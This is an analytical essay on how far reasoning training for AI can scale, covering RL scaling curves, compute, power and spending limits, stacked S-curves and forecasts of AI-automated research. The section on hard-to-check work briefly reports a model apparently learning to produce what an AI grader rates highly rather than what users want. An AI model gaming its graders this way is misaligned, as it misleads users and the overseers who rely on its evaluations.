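Developers can probably push training for reasoning well beyond its late-2026 level, but not by increasing its computing power tenfold every few months, as OpenAI did when the method was new. Gains from any single training run eventually level off, but progress has continued because developers keep changing the training method, starting from better base models and using more computation for each answer. Money is the limit whose timing is easiest to estimate. If Anthropic's spending on computing kept growing at its 2026 rate, it would pass $2 trillion a year by late 2029.

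### Where the gains come from

Reasoning gains start with a capable base model. Developers usually measure a base model by its loss, or log-perplexity, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that began to settle open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token (a word or part of one) rose from 37% to 40% to 47%.

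Loss cannot reach zero, because no model can predict text perfectly, and OpenAI does not know what the minimum is. OpenAI expects loss to fall more slowly near the minimum, but expects each small improvement there to bring a larger gain in ability. If so, capability could keep rising while the loss curve flattens.

Loss also misses much of what makes a model good at reasoning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, sets OpenAI's losses beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

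| Model | Loss of the base model | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better base model than GPT-4o but no training for reasoning, and it scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o.

The extra points came from reinforcement learning and from the longer answers it taught models to write. In GRPO, a common version of the method, the model attempts each problem several times, often 16, and learns from how each attempt's score compares with the group's average. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model solves a problem only once in a thousand tries, all 16 attempts fail 98% of the time.

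A model learns less and less from a fixed set of problems, because it masters the easier ones and almost never gets a useful signal from the hardest. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the order in which the model meets problems, can help it learn from harder ones. Reinforcement learning is also inefficient, as the title of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* suggests. A mark of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, even after an attempt of 16,000 tokens, whereas a model in pretraining gets feedback on every token it predicts.

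A model can use more computation on each answer by working for longer or making several attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 - (1 - p)^k. With p at 10%, ten attempts give 65%, twenty give 88% and forty give 98.5%. The second doubling takes twice as many extra attempts as the first and adds less than half as many percentage points. If p is zero, extra attempts don't help. Someone must also pick out the right answer, which is easy only where a computer can check it.

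A developer pays for training once, but longer answers add to the cost of every question. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that this makes recent progress expensive to use. Epoch AI agrees that, for tasks a model can solve at all, extra computation per answer is often more cost-effective than more reinforcement learning. But it replies that the price of any given capability falls quickly, and that reinforcement learning lets models solve some tasks they couldn't solve before with any amount of computation per answer.

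### What one training curve can predict

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, carried out the first large study of how these returns shrink. It took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, on mathematics problems. They then measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection, and fitted this curve:

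R(C) = R₀ + (A - R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, R(C) is the pass rate after an amount of compute C, and A is the ceiling. C_mid and B describe efficiency. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate climbs. Their largest run had a B of about 1.7. At that value, the model has made 76% of its total gain at twice C_mid, 91% at four times and 97% at eight times.

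This curve is logistic when plotted against the logarithm of compute. If compute grows exponentially, the curve is also logistic over time, and faster growth in compute shortens it. With a B of 1.7, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes about 22 months if compute grows fourfold a year, and four and a half months if it grows tenfold every four months. The rapid early expansion of reinforcement learning would therefore have brought forward both the gains and the flattening of any one recipe.

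An S-curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65% as it continued to 100,000. A power law, the formula researchers normally use for base models, predicted 100% from the same data. The comparison slightly favours the S-curve, because its ceiling was restricted to between 45% and 80%. Its midpoint was also restricted to at most 40,000 GPU-hours, so every possible fit was past its midpoint by the end of the data. Khatri and colleagues have therefore not found a way to predict a ceiling before the inflection point.

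Their 65% is the ceiling for one model, one recipe and one collection of problems. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling of an earlier recipe from 52% to 61%. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling, as did processing more problems at each step. A much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute. Many other changes affected only how fast the model approached its ceiling.

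The gains from these improvements are not additive. Removing the more precise arithmetic from the finished recipe barely changed the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling. But performance across the field can keep rising long after each separate run has flattened, when many teams look for better recipes, build larger models and write new problems.

The study's small scale also limits what we can learn from it about the leading developers. Even at $10 per GPU-hour, its largest run would have cost $1 million. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

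Later studies found the ceiling harder to estimate. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and fitted both the S-curve above and a straight line, on which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same gain. Both fitted almost perfectly. When they continued to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute, a small change in the training problems determined which forecast was right. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one also trained on some coding problems flattened as the S-curve predicted.

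Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used the straight line because most of their runs covered only the early part of the S-curve, where the ceiling has little effect on the data. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law exists for arbitrary training environments. *Predictable GRPO* (2026), however, derives the plateau from the mechanics of training, as a state in which the process settles, instead of just fitting it to the data. So there is good reason to expect each run to flatten, but there is no general formula for predicting when.

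### Did the rapid growth in compute end in 2026?

Epoch AI argued in 2025, as *METR Time Horizons* did in 2026, that compute for reasoning training could grow unusually fast only until it took up a large share of total training compute, and that progress might slow after that. OpenAI had used ten times as much compute to train o3 for reasoning as it had used for o1 four months earlier, while total training compute was growing only about fourfold a year.

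Epoch estimated that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model about as capable as o1, had used 6 × 10²³ operations for reinforcement learning. The largest training runs had used more than 10²⁶, about 170 times as many. If reasoning compute grew tenfold every four months and total training compute grew fourfold a year, the gap would close in about 11 months, and reasoning compute could then grow no faster than the total. Epoch expected the gap to close within a year or so. It also warned that developers might run out of suitable problems, but said that better data or algorithms could keep progress fast after the growth in compute slowed.

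Reinforcement learning does seem to have become a large part of training on roughly that schedule. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026) attributed major capability gains over the previous months to increased compute for reinforcement learning. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports a February statement by a manager at Scale AI that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale AI supplies training data to developers, so the figure describes its own work and not how developers use their chips. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026) cites a disclosure by Cursor, which makes programming tools, that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute for reinforcement learning after pretraining than for pretraining itself.

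Yet the slowdown that Epoch thought possible had not shown up in broad capability scores by November 2026. One likely reason is that base models began to improve again. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the figures are based on a small amount of text.

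Total training compute could also grow. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. At the prices in Epoch AI's 2025 article, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $200 million, or 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning runs at 5% to 20% of the chips' top speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining. Even so, Anthropic could put much more compute into a single model by taking it from experiments or from serving customers.

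Developers can also slow down by choice. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release while it tightened security and monitoring, and that it kept its largest planned training run on hold. A forecaster who saw only the scores could mistake a deliberate slowdown for a technical limit.

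### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what its base model can already do, the base model's abilities limit how far this training can be pushed. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case for this view. It compared models by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Reasoning models solved more problems when k was small, but their base models caught up or overtook them when k was large.

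Training can raise a model's first-try accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve when given many tries. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any given try. Its first-try accuracy is 10%, but with 256 tries at each problem, it will almost certainly solve all ten. If training raises its chance to 90% on six of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other four, first-try accuracy rises to 54%, but the model can solve only six problems even with 256 tries at each.

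Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning paths that their trained versions used. Distillation from a stronger model did add new paths.

The most precise recent support comes from *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter model's first-try accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These replacements affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with the word "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain.

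The base model could evidently carry out most of the steps once something else had made a few decisions for it. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so training had also reduced variety somewhat. But those few decisions added something the base model did not supply itself. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the base model's own first choices at the same kind of points, after the same opening word, they recovered only about half of the gain.

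Other replies to Yue and colleagues found cases where training widened the range of problems that a model could solve. Cheng and colleagues raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved. On most mathematics tests, training improved first attempts but reduced the number of problems solved overall. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 72% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also prove that changing only how often a model uses its existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves.

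Chess makes the question easier to study, because a computer can check every move. Shen and colleagues trained small models on human games, then on worked examples, and finally with reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it raised the probability of correct moves that the models had almost never played, but also of some wrong moves. Models with better pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning and reached higher scores after it. As the total training compute for their 20-million-parameter model grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%.

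On balance, these experiments suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model succeeds at things the base model could already do, and that it expands what the model can do in practice most where success was very rare. The experiments used fairly small models and far less training than the leading developers can afford, so they are weak evidence about the newest systems. Khatri and colleagues cite an earlier study, ProRL, in which training a small model for longer did uncover new solution strategies.

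The dispute matters less for the next few years than it may seem. For a user who gets only one attempt, raising the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 adds a new ability, even if the base model could have succeeded with enough tries. Greater reliability also lets a model finish longer tasks. If any mistake ruins a task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and raising that rate to 99.9% increases the number to about 690. Training that improves only reliability could therefore let a model finish tasks ten times as long.

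If the base model sets a ceiling on reasoning, progress in reasoning would eventually depend on progress in pretraining. The two kinds of progress already alternate. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* attributes the improvements from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, entirely to post-training, because the models in each pair share a base model. The next base model then gives reinforcement learning a better starting point.

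### Chips, power, data and money

All three sources of reasoning gains need chips, and the leading developers have grown partly by taking a larger share of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If OpenAI took over every other AI chip in the world, its compute would grow about eightfold, which is only 18 months of growth at fourfold a year. If the five together took over all the remaining chips, they could grow at that rate for a little over six months.

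After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* calculates that this supply rose 1,000-fold between the start of 2022 and the spring of 2026, or nearly fivefold a year. Much of that growth used up slack that existed before ChatGPT. Chip factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch production to AI. They can switch only once, so further growth will depend more on building new factories.

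Electricity becomes a problem on a similar timescale. Suppose a developer uses 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If its compute grows fourfold a year and its chips do 40% more work per unit of energy each year, it would need about 8 gigawatts after two years, 23 after three, and 67 after four. Average electricity use in the United States is roughly 20 times the three-year figure. Developers could secure 8 gigawatts with enough money and planning, but 67 would require building power stations on a national scale.

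Data is a less definite limit, because reinforcement learning needs practice problems more than it needs text. Developers buy these problems as environments, which are simulated workplaces with a way of marking the result. ChinaTalk explains that to teach slide-making, a supplier might build a copy of PowerPoint and hire consultants to write the marking scheme. Dwarkesh, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, argues that a good environment must also let a model repeat a task cheaply thousands of times. A thousand AI agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but they cannot all practise on Amazon's real checkout page. Building imitation websites takes a lot of human labour, which may be one reason AI has learned to use websites more slowly than it has learned to program. More money can buy more environments, so a shortage would first raise costs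 rather than suddenly halt progress.

Money is therefore the underlying limit. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 its annual rate was nearly $40 billion. Three more years of fourfold growth would bring that to about $2.5 trillion a year, roughly the annual output of Italy. *METR Time Horizons* similarly projects that continuing to scale after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars.

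Demand for reasoning models is strong enough to support some of this growth. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that business users each sent 3.5 times as many weekly requests to its most capable reasoning models in late November 2026 as in late April, and 1.4 times as many to its models overall. But no company can quadruple its spending every year for long, and Anthropic's spending growth would probably have to slow before the end of the decade.

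Slower spending would not by itself create a ceiling. If each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain in capability, cutting compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year would halve the pace of progress from this source, with each gain taking 40 months instead of 20.

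## Will new methods or AI-run research start another curve?

If the gains from training for reasoning slow down, a new method could start another curve. One probably will eventually, since training for reasoning started a second curve in 2024, but nobody can reliably predict when. AI-run research might make that happen sooner. Published estimates suggest that AI does not yet speed up its own development enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, but they vary widely on how close it is to doing so.

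### How S-curves stack

The speed record for aircraft rose for decades as one kind of engine replaced another. Propeller aircraft improved until they approached their limits, then turbojets took over and improved until they approached theirs. Ramjets, which use an aircraft's speed to compress incoming air, came last. The record is an example of stacked S-curves, in which successive technologies each follow their own S-curve and together produce a long rise. Someone who fitted an S-curve to the records of the 1930s might have estimated the limit of propeller aircraft well but badly underestimated how fast later aircraft would fly.

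The stack ended with ramjets. Astral Codex Ten puts their limit at about 3,500 km/h and says nothing better followed because economic and regulatory will was lacking. The American SR-71 spy plane, whose engines worked partly as ramjets, set the current record in 1976. Faster flight was physically possible. The rocket-powered X-15 had reached about 7,300 km/h in 1967, but it does not count towards the record because a bomber carried it into the air. To predict the end of the stack, a forecaster would have needed to know what governments would pay for as well as what engineers could build.

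Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, made S-curves popular among managers with *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He plotted a technology's performance against the effort companies put into it. Effort improves performance only a little at first, then a lot, then less and less as the technology nears its physical limits. Foster argued that established companies often keep spending on the flat part of an old curve while newcomers start to climb the next one.

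This advice is useful only if a company can tell when its curve is flattening. Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School tested the idea on the disk drive industry in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992) and doubted it. Components followed S-curves, but the curves flattened at different levels for different manufacturers, and some companies got far more out of an old component than their competitors did. Christensen also suggested that progress may slow because a company expects a technology to mature and stops investing in it. Companies that switched early to new components gained no strategic advantage over those that kept improving the old ones.

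Base models may be a recent example of this. Improvement in the loss of OpenAI's models slowed for a long time while developers were putting much of their effort into reasoning, and a forecaster in 2025 could easily have mistaken the slowdown for a ceiling.

### A theorem about stacked curves

Ge and colleagues, who fitted S-curves to METR's data, also proved a theorem about what happens when several S-curves multiply together. They write capability as a product of k logistic curves:

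f(x) = σ(x - a) · σ(x - 2a) · … · σ(x - ka)

Here x is time, and σ is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and an early growth rate of 1. The curves have their midpoints at times a, 2a and so on up to ka, where a is at least 2. Before time 0, every curve is far below its ceiling, and f grows almost exactly in proportion to exp(kx). After the last midpoint, f is at least a quarter of its final ceiling and has little room left to grow.

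In the long middle period, f is roughly

f(x) ≈ exp(-(a/2)(k - x/a)²)

Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives a growth rate of k - x/a. The rate starts at k and falls by one each time another spacing passes, until it reaches zero at the last midpoint. This happens because the percentage growth rates of multiplied quantities add up. A curve well short of its midpoint contributes 1 to the total, and a curve well past it contributes almost nothing. The growth rate is therefore roughly the number of curves that have not yet bent. (The approximation is about half a unit too low for most of the middle period, but the slope is right.)

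For example, take four curves that would each double every 12 months on their own, with midpoints three years apart:

| Stage | Curves still growing quickly | Doubling time of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Long before the first midpoint | 4 | 3 months |
| Halfway between the first and second midpoints | 3 | About 4 months |
| Halfway between the second and third | 2 | 6 months |
| Halfway between the third and fourth | 1 | About 12 months |
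| Long after the fourth | 0 | No further doubling |

Growth from a fixed stack of curves slows throughout. The doubling time stays constant only if a new curve joins each time an old one passes its midpoint. The middle period, which Ge and colleagues describe as continued exponential growth, is not exponential in the usual sense. They note that the base of the exponent shrinks, which means the doubling time lengthens.

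The theorem also makes the simplifying assumption that all k technologies raise capability from the start, including those that nobody has invented yet. The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data avoids this by multiplying base capability by 1 plus a reasoning term, so reasoning has no effect until it arrives. If later technologies work like that too, the pace of progress depends on how often they arrive and how much each one raises capability. Suppose each eventually makes the tasks AI can complete 32 times as long, which is five doublings. One new technology every 20 months would give an average doubling time of 4 months, and one every 40 months would give 8 months. Under either version, growth eventually stops if there are no more new curves.

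### What might a third curve be?

Base models followed by reasoning fit the idea of an added curve fairly well. METR's doubling time became shorter in 2024, which the theorem's fixed stack does not allow but a new method could easily explain. The fit is less exact in the details, since base models have improved again and "reasoning" covers several changes. One new method since 2019 is also far too little evidence to estimate how often such methods appear. Ge and colleagues say that forecasting AI depends on whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they leave that question to others.

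Another curve could start with a method that lets models learn from much less data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that AI will probably need new paradigms to do this. A model that learned as efficiently as a person could pick up a new field from a few examples, so developers would no longer have to build thousands of practice environments for that field.

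Teams of AI agents might also start another curve. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* concludes that adding agents speeds up work much more than it helps with harder problems. In the clearest experiments with larger teams, the gains on hard problems were logarithmic or worse. With logarithmic gains, going from 10,000 agents to 100,000 helps only as much as going from 1 to 10. Naam admits that the data are limited, but they suggest that this curve may flatten early.

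A third curve could also come from a steady supply of smaller improvements rather than a single idea, and AI systems may be able to find them. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling of reinforcement learning with a series of technical changes, none of which would count as a breakthrough.

### When AI research feeds on itself

Unlike the other candidates, AI-run research could make new methods appear faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which better AI systems do more of the research that produces still better systems. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. The paper cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

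A loop like this always adds something, but it does not always run away. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when it would. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. In their basic model, the condition is

e₁ + e₂ · e₃ > 1

Each e is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Here e₁ is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of further improvement. It is usually low because the easy improvements come first. The other two are e₂, the effect of AI capability on that rate, and e₃, the effect of better algorithms on capability. With made-up values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the total, e₁ + e₂e₃, is 0.8, so the growth rate falls as algorithms improve. If AI became more useful for research and e₂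 rose to 0.8, the total would be 1.04 and growth would accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, for self-sustaining acceleration, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has actually raised it by about 9% since coding agents launched. Over ten points, a 9% effect would multiply productivity by 2.4, and a 15% effect would multiply it by four. They find that the effect has been growing, so they do not rule out reaching 15% soon. However, the 9% estimate depends on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which are not very reliable. Two of the co-authors, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration very loose and the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link.

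Chan and colleagues look further ahead, to a time when AI does all the research. The pace of progress would then depend on whether the automated workforce grows faster than improvements get harder to find. They measure this balance with r, the returns to research effort. Progress fades if r is below 1, stays steady at 1 and accelerates above it. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

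AI-run research could face many obstacles, including a shortage of the computing power researchers need to test ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how far labour can replace computing power in research. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited evidence that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, though nobody knows whether they must.

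Training time also limits progress, because a large run can take three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that progress cannot shoot up towards infinity unless the time needed for each round of improvement quickly approaches zero. If every generation of AI needed a three-month training run, growth could still be faster than exponential, but only if each generation brought a bigger proportional gain than the one before. Developers can partly avoid the wait by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training.

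### The case for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, AI reaches this level when a company would rather do its research with AI and no human researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

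Their biggest piece of evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They then use several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive:

| Basis of the forecast | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
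| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste (its judgement about which ideas to pursue) | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing effect of each ECI point on research | July or December 2027 |
| A simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, limited to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

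The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods use data from the same company. The earliest date also depends heavily on how the group selected its simulations. The group kept only the runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, so it used only the fastest few per cent. Even in the most aggressive version of its model, that speed-up had less than a 4% chance. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the forecast moved later.

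The 1.7 is uncertain too. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true multiple were 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be 1.24. Small changes in the assumed effect of AI on research speed have shifted AI Futures Project's forecasts substantially. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less.

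Others who take the evidence seriously are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028. His forecast seems a more reasonable reading of a single company's partly secret data.

### The case that the loop is too weak

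The futurist Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the feedback loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and expects AI to eventually improve itself without human help. But Naam doubts that even fully automated research would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough, because it would face diminishing returns.

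If a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, meaning that every gain leads to another of the same size, Naam's range corresponds to a strength between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, a gain of 1 leads to a further 0.2, then 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25. At 0.1, the total is 1.11. With feedback this weak, AI would speed up its own development somewhat, but most of the progress would still depend on people, chips and money. Small differences in strength matter far more near 1, and a strength of 0.9 would multiply every gain by ten.

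Naam's figure is far more pessimistic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, whose 9% would only need to be about 1.7 times as large to reach their threshold. The two calculations use different models, so the ratios are not directly comparable. Naam also calls the calibration tentative and wants better data.

One of Naam's supporting arguments is already weaker. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam saw no sign in September that AI progress was accelerating. Six weeks later, METR reported a sign of acceleration at Anthropic, although Naam objects that Anthropic withheld the best evidence for it.

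### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the disagreement is about how much more research a larger workforce produces. Naam points out that Chan and colleagues assume that doubling the effective research workforce makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, if the difficulty of further improvements stays the same. On that assumption, a workforce ten times as large would improve software about 24 times as fast. If the pace of improvement instead grew with the workforce raised to the power of 0.2, a workforce ten times as large would increase the pace only about 1.6 times, and doubling the pace would take a workforce 32 times as large.

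The experiments with teams of agents that Naam reviews support the lower figures, but they probably understate what a large AI workforce could do. Most of them put many agents on the same hard problem, whereas an AI company has thousands of separate problems that agents can work on in parallel. Naam accepts that more agents solve many problems faster. The assumption of 2.6 looks optimistic, though, because researchers often duplicate each other's work and have to share limited computing power.

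The two sides also extrapolate from different evidence. Naam emphasises how little AI can do alone today. At OpenAI, models working without human help succeeded only 86% of the time on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Lifland and colleagues emphasise how quickly the numbers are changing, as Anthropic's jump from 1% to 26% illustrates. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, notes that AI went from failing at four-digit sums to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. If abilities can grow that fast, low success rates today are weak evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2028.

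The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has become more expensive. They think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That alone does not rule out an intelligence explosion, because AI's ability to find ideas could grow faster than the difficulty of finding them.

### Delegated tasks and actual progress

A company can delegate a large share of its research tasks without progressing much faster. Suppose Anthropic's 26% is a share of working time and those tasks no longer take any human time. The same staff could then do 1.35 times as much work, because the other 74% would still take as long. For AI to make progress 1.7 times as fast, it must also speed up the rest of the work or do valuable work that nobody would otherwise have done.

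Tokens and delegated tasks are poor measures of research progress. Naam reports that tokens per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If that relationship continued, doubling the number of experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens. The number of experiments may not capture all of the benefit, since AI could help researchers choose better ones, and a shortage of chips may have limited how many they could run.

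Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that this problem will grow, with more waste and repetition as companies add agents and computing power. It draws on Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

Patel argues that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI already excels. Both reward persistence and connecting ideas from different fields, and both let a system check its results. Once AI matches the best human researchers, Patel expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, by working ten times as fast and never stopping.

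But faster research does not necessarily start a new curve. If AI mostly improves existing methods, progress will reach their ceilings sooner, and a curve with four years of growth left could flatten in two. A new curve requires methods with higher ceilings, and testing those is harder than checking a mathematical proof. Chan and colleagues warn that cheap experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, though they think researchers may learn to extrapolate better. If researchers don't, even a very capable AI will have to wait for expensive training runs to find out which of its ideas work.

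## Do the gains carry over to work that is hard to check?

The gains from training for reasoning carry over only partly to work that is hard to check. AI does much worse on everyday research tasks than its benchmark scores suggest, and people still supply most of the ideas. During 2026, AI got better both at these tasks and at coming up with ideas. It may be improving more slowly at this work than on benchmarks, but the best workplace data cover only a few months, which is too short to reveal an inflection point.

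### Why hard-to-check work lags behind

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can mark each attempt quickly and reliably. But a team may have to run experiments for weeks to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and even a good choice can fail through bad luck.

Developers can have a person or another AI model mark work that a simple program cannot, but these markers make mistakes. If a marker is right 75% of the time, good work passes 75% of the time and bad work passes 25% of the time. That gap of 50 percentage points is half the gap a perfect marker would give, so the model needs roughly four times as many attempts to learn the same amount. If the marker is right 60% of the time, the gap is 20 points and the model needs about 25 times as many attempts.

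A marker's random mistakes average out over many attempts, but the model learns any consistent bias. If the marker gives higher marks to long, confident reports, training will make reports longer and more confident whether or not they are correct. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship model, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. His judgement is based on early use, not measurement, but it is consistent with the effect of training on a biased marker.

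Benchmarks favour the same kind of work as reinforcement learning. Most use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, as Lee notes in the newsletter Understanding AI. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its original tasks differ from real ones. A program can score every task, which leaves less room for judgement. No task involves working with or against other AI agents, few require the careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalise mistakes.

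The way developers choose benchmark tasks may also exaggerate the pace of progress. In its January note, METR says it mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in one or two years. Such a test rarely includes work that will stay out of reach for a decade. Scores could therefore keep climbing even if progress on the rest of a job is slow or has stopped.

### How AI agents do on OpenAI's own research

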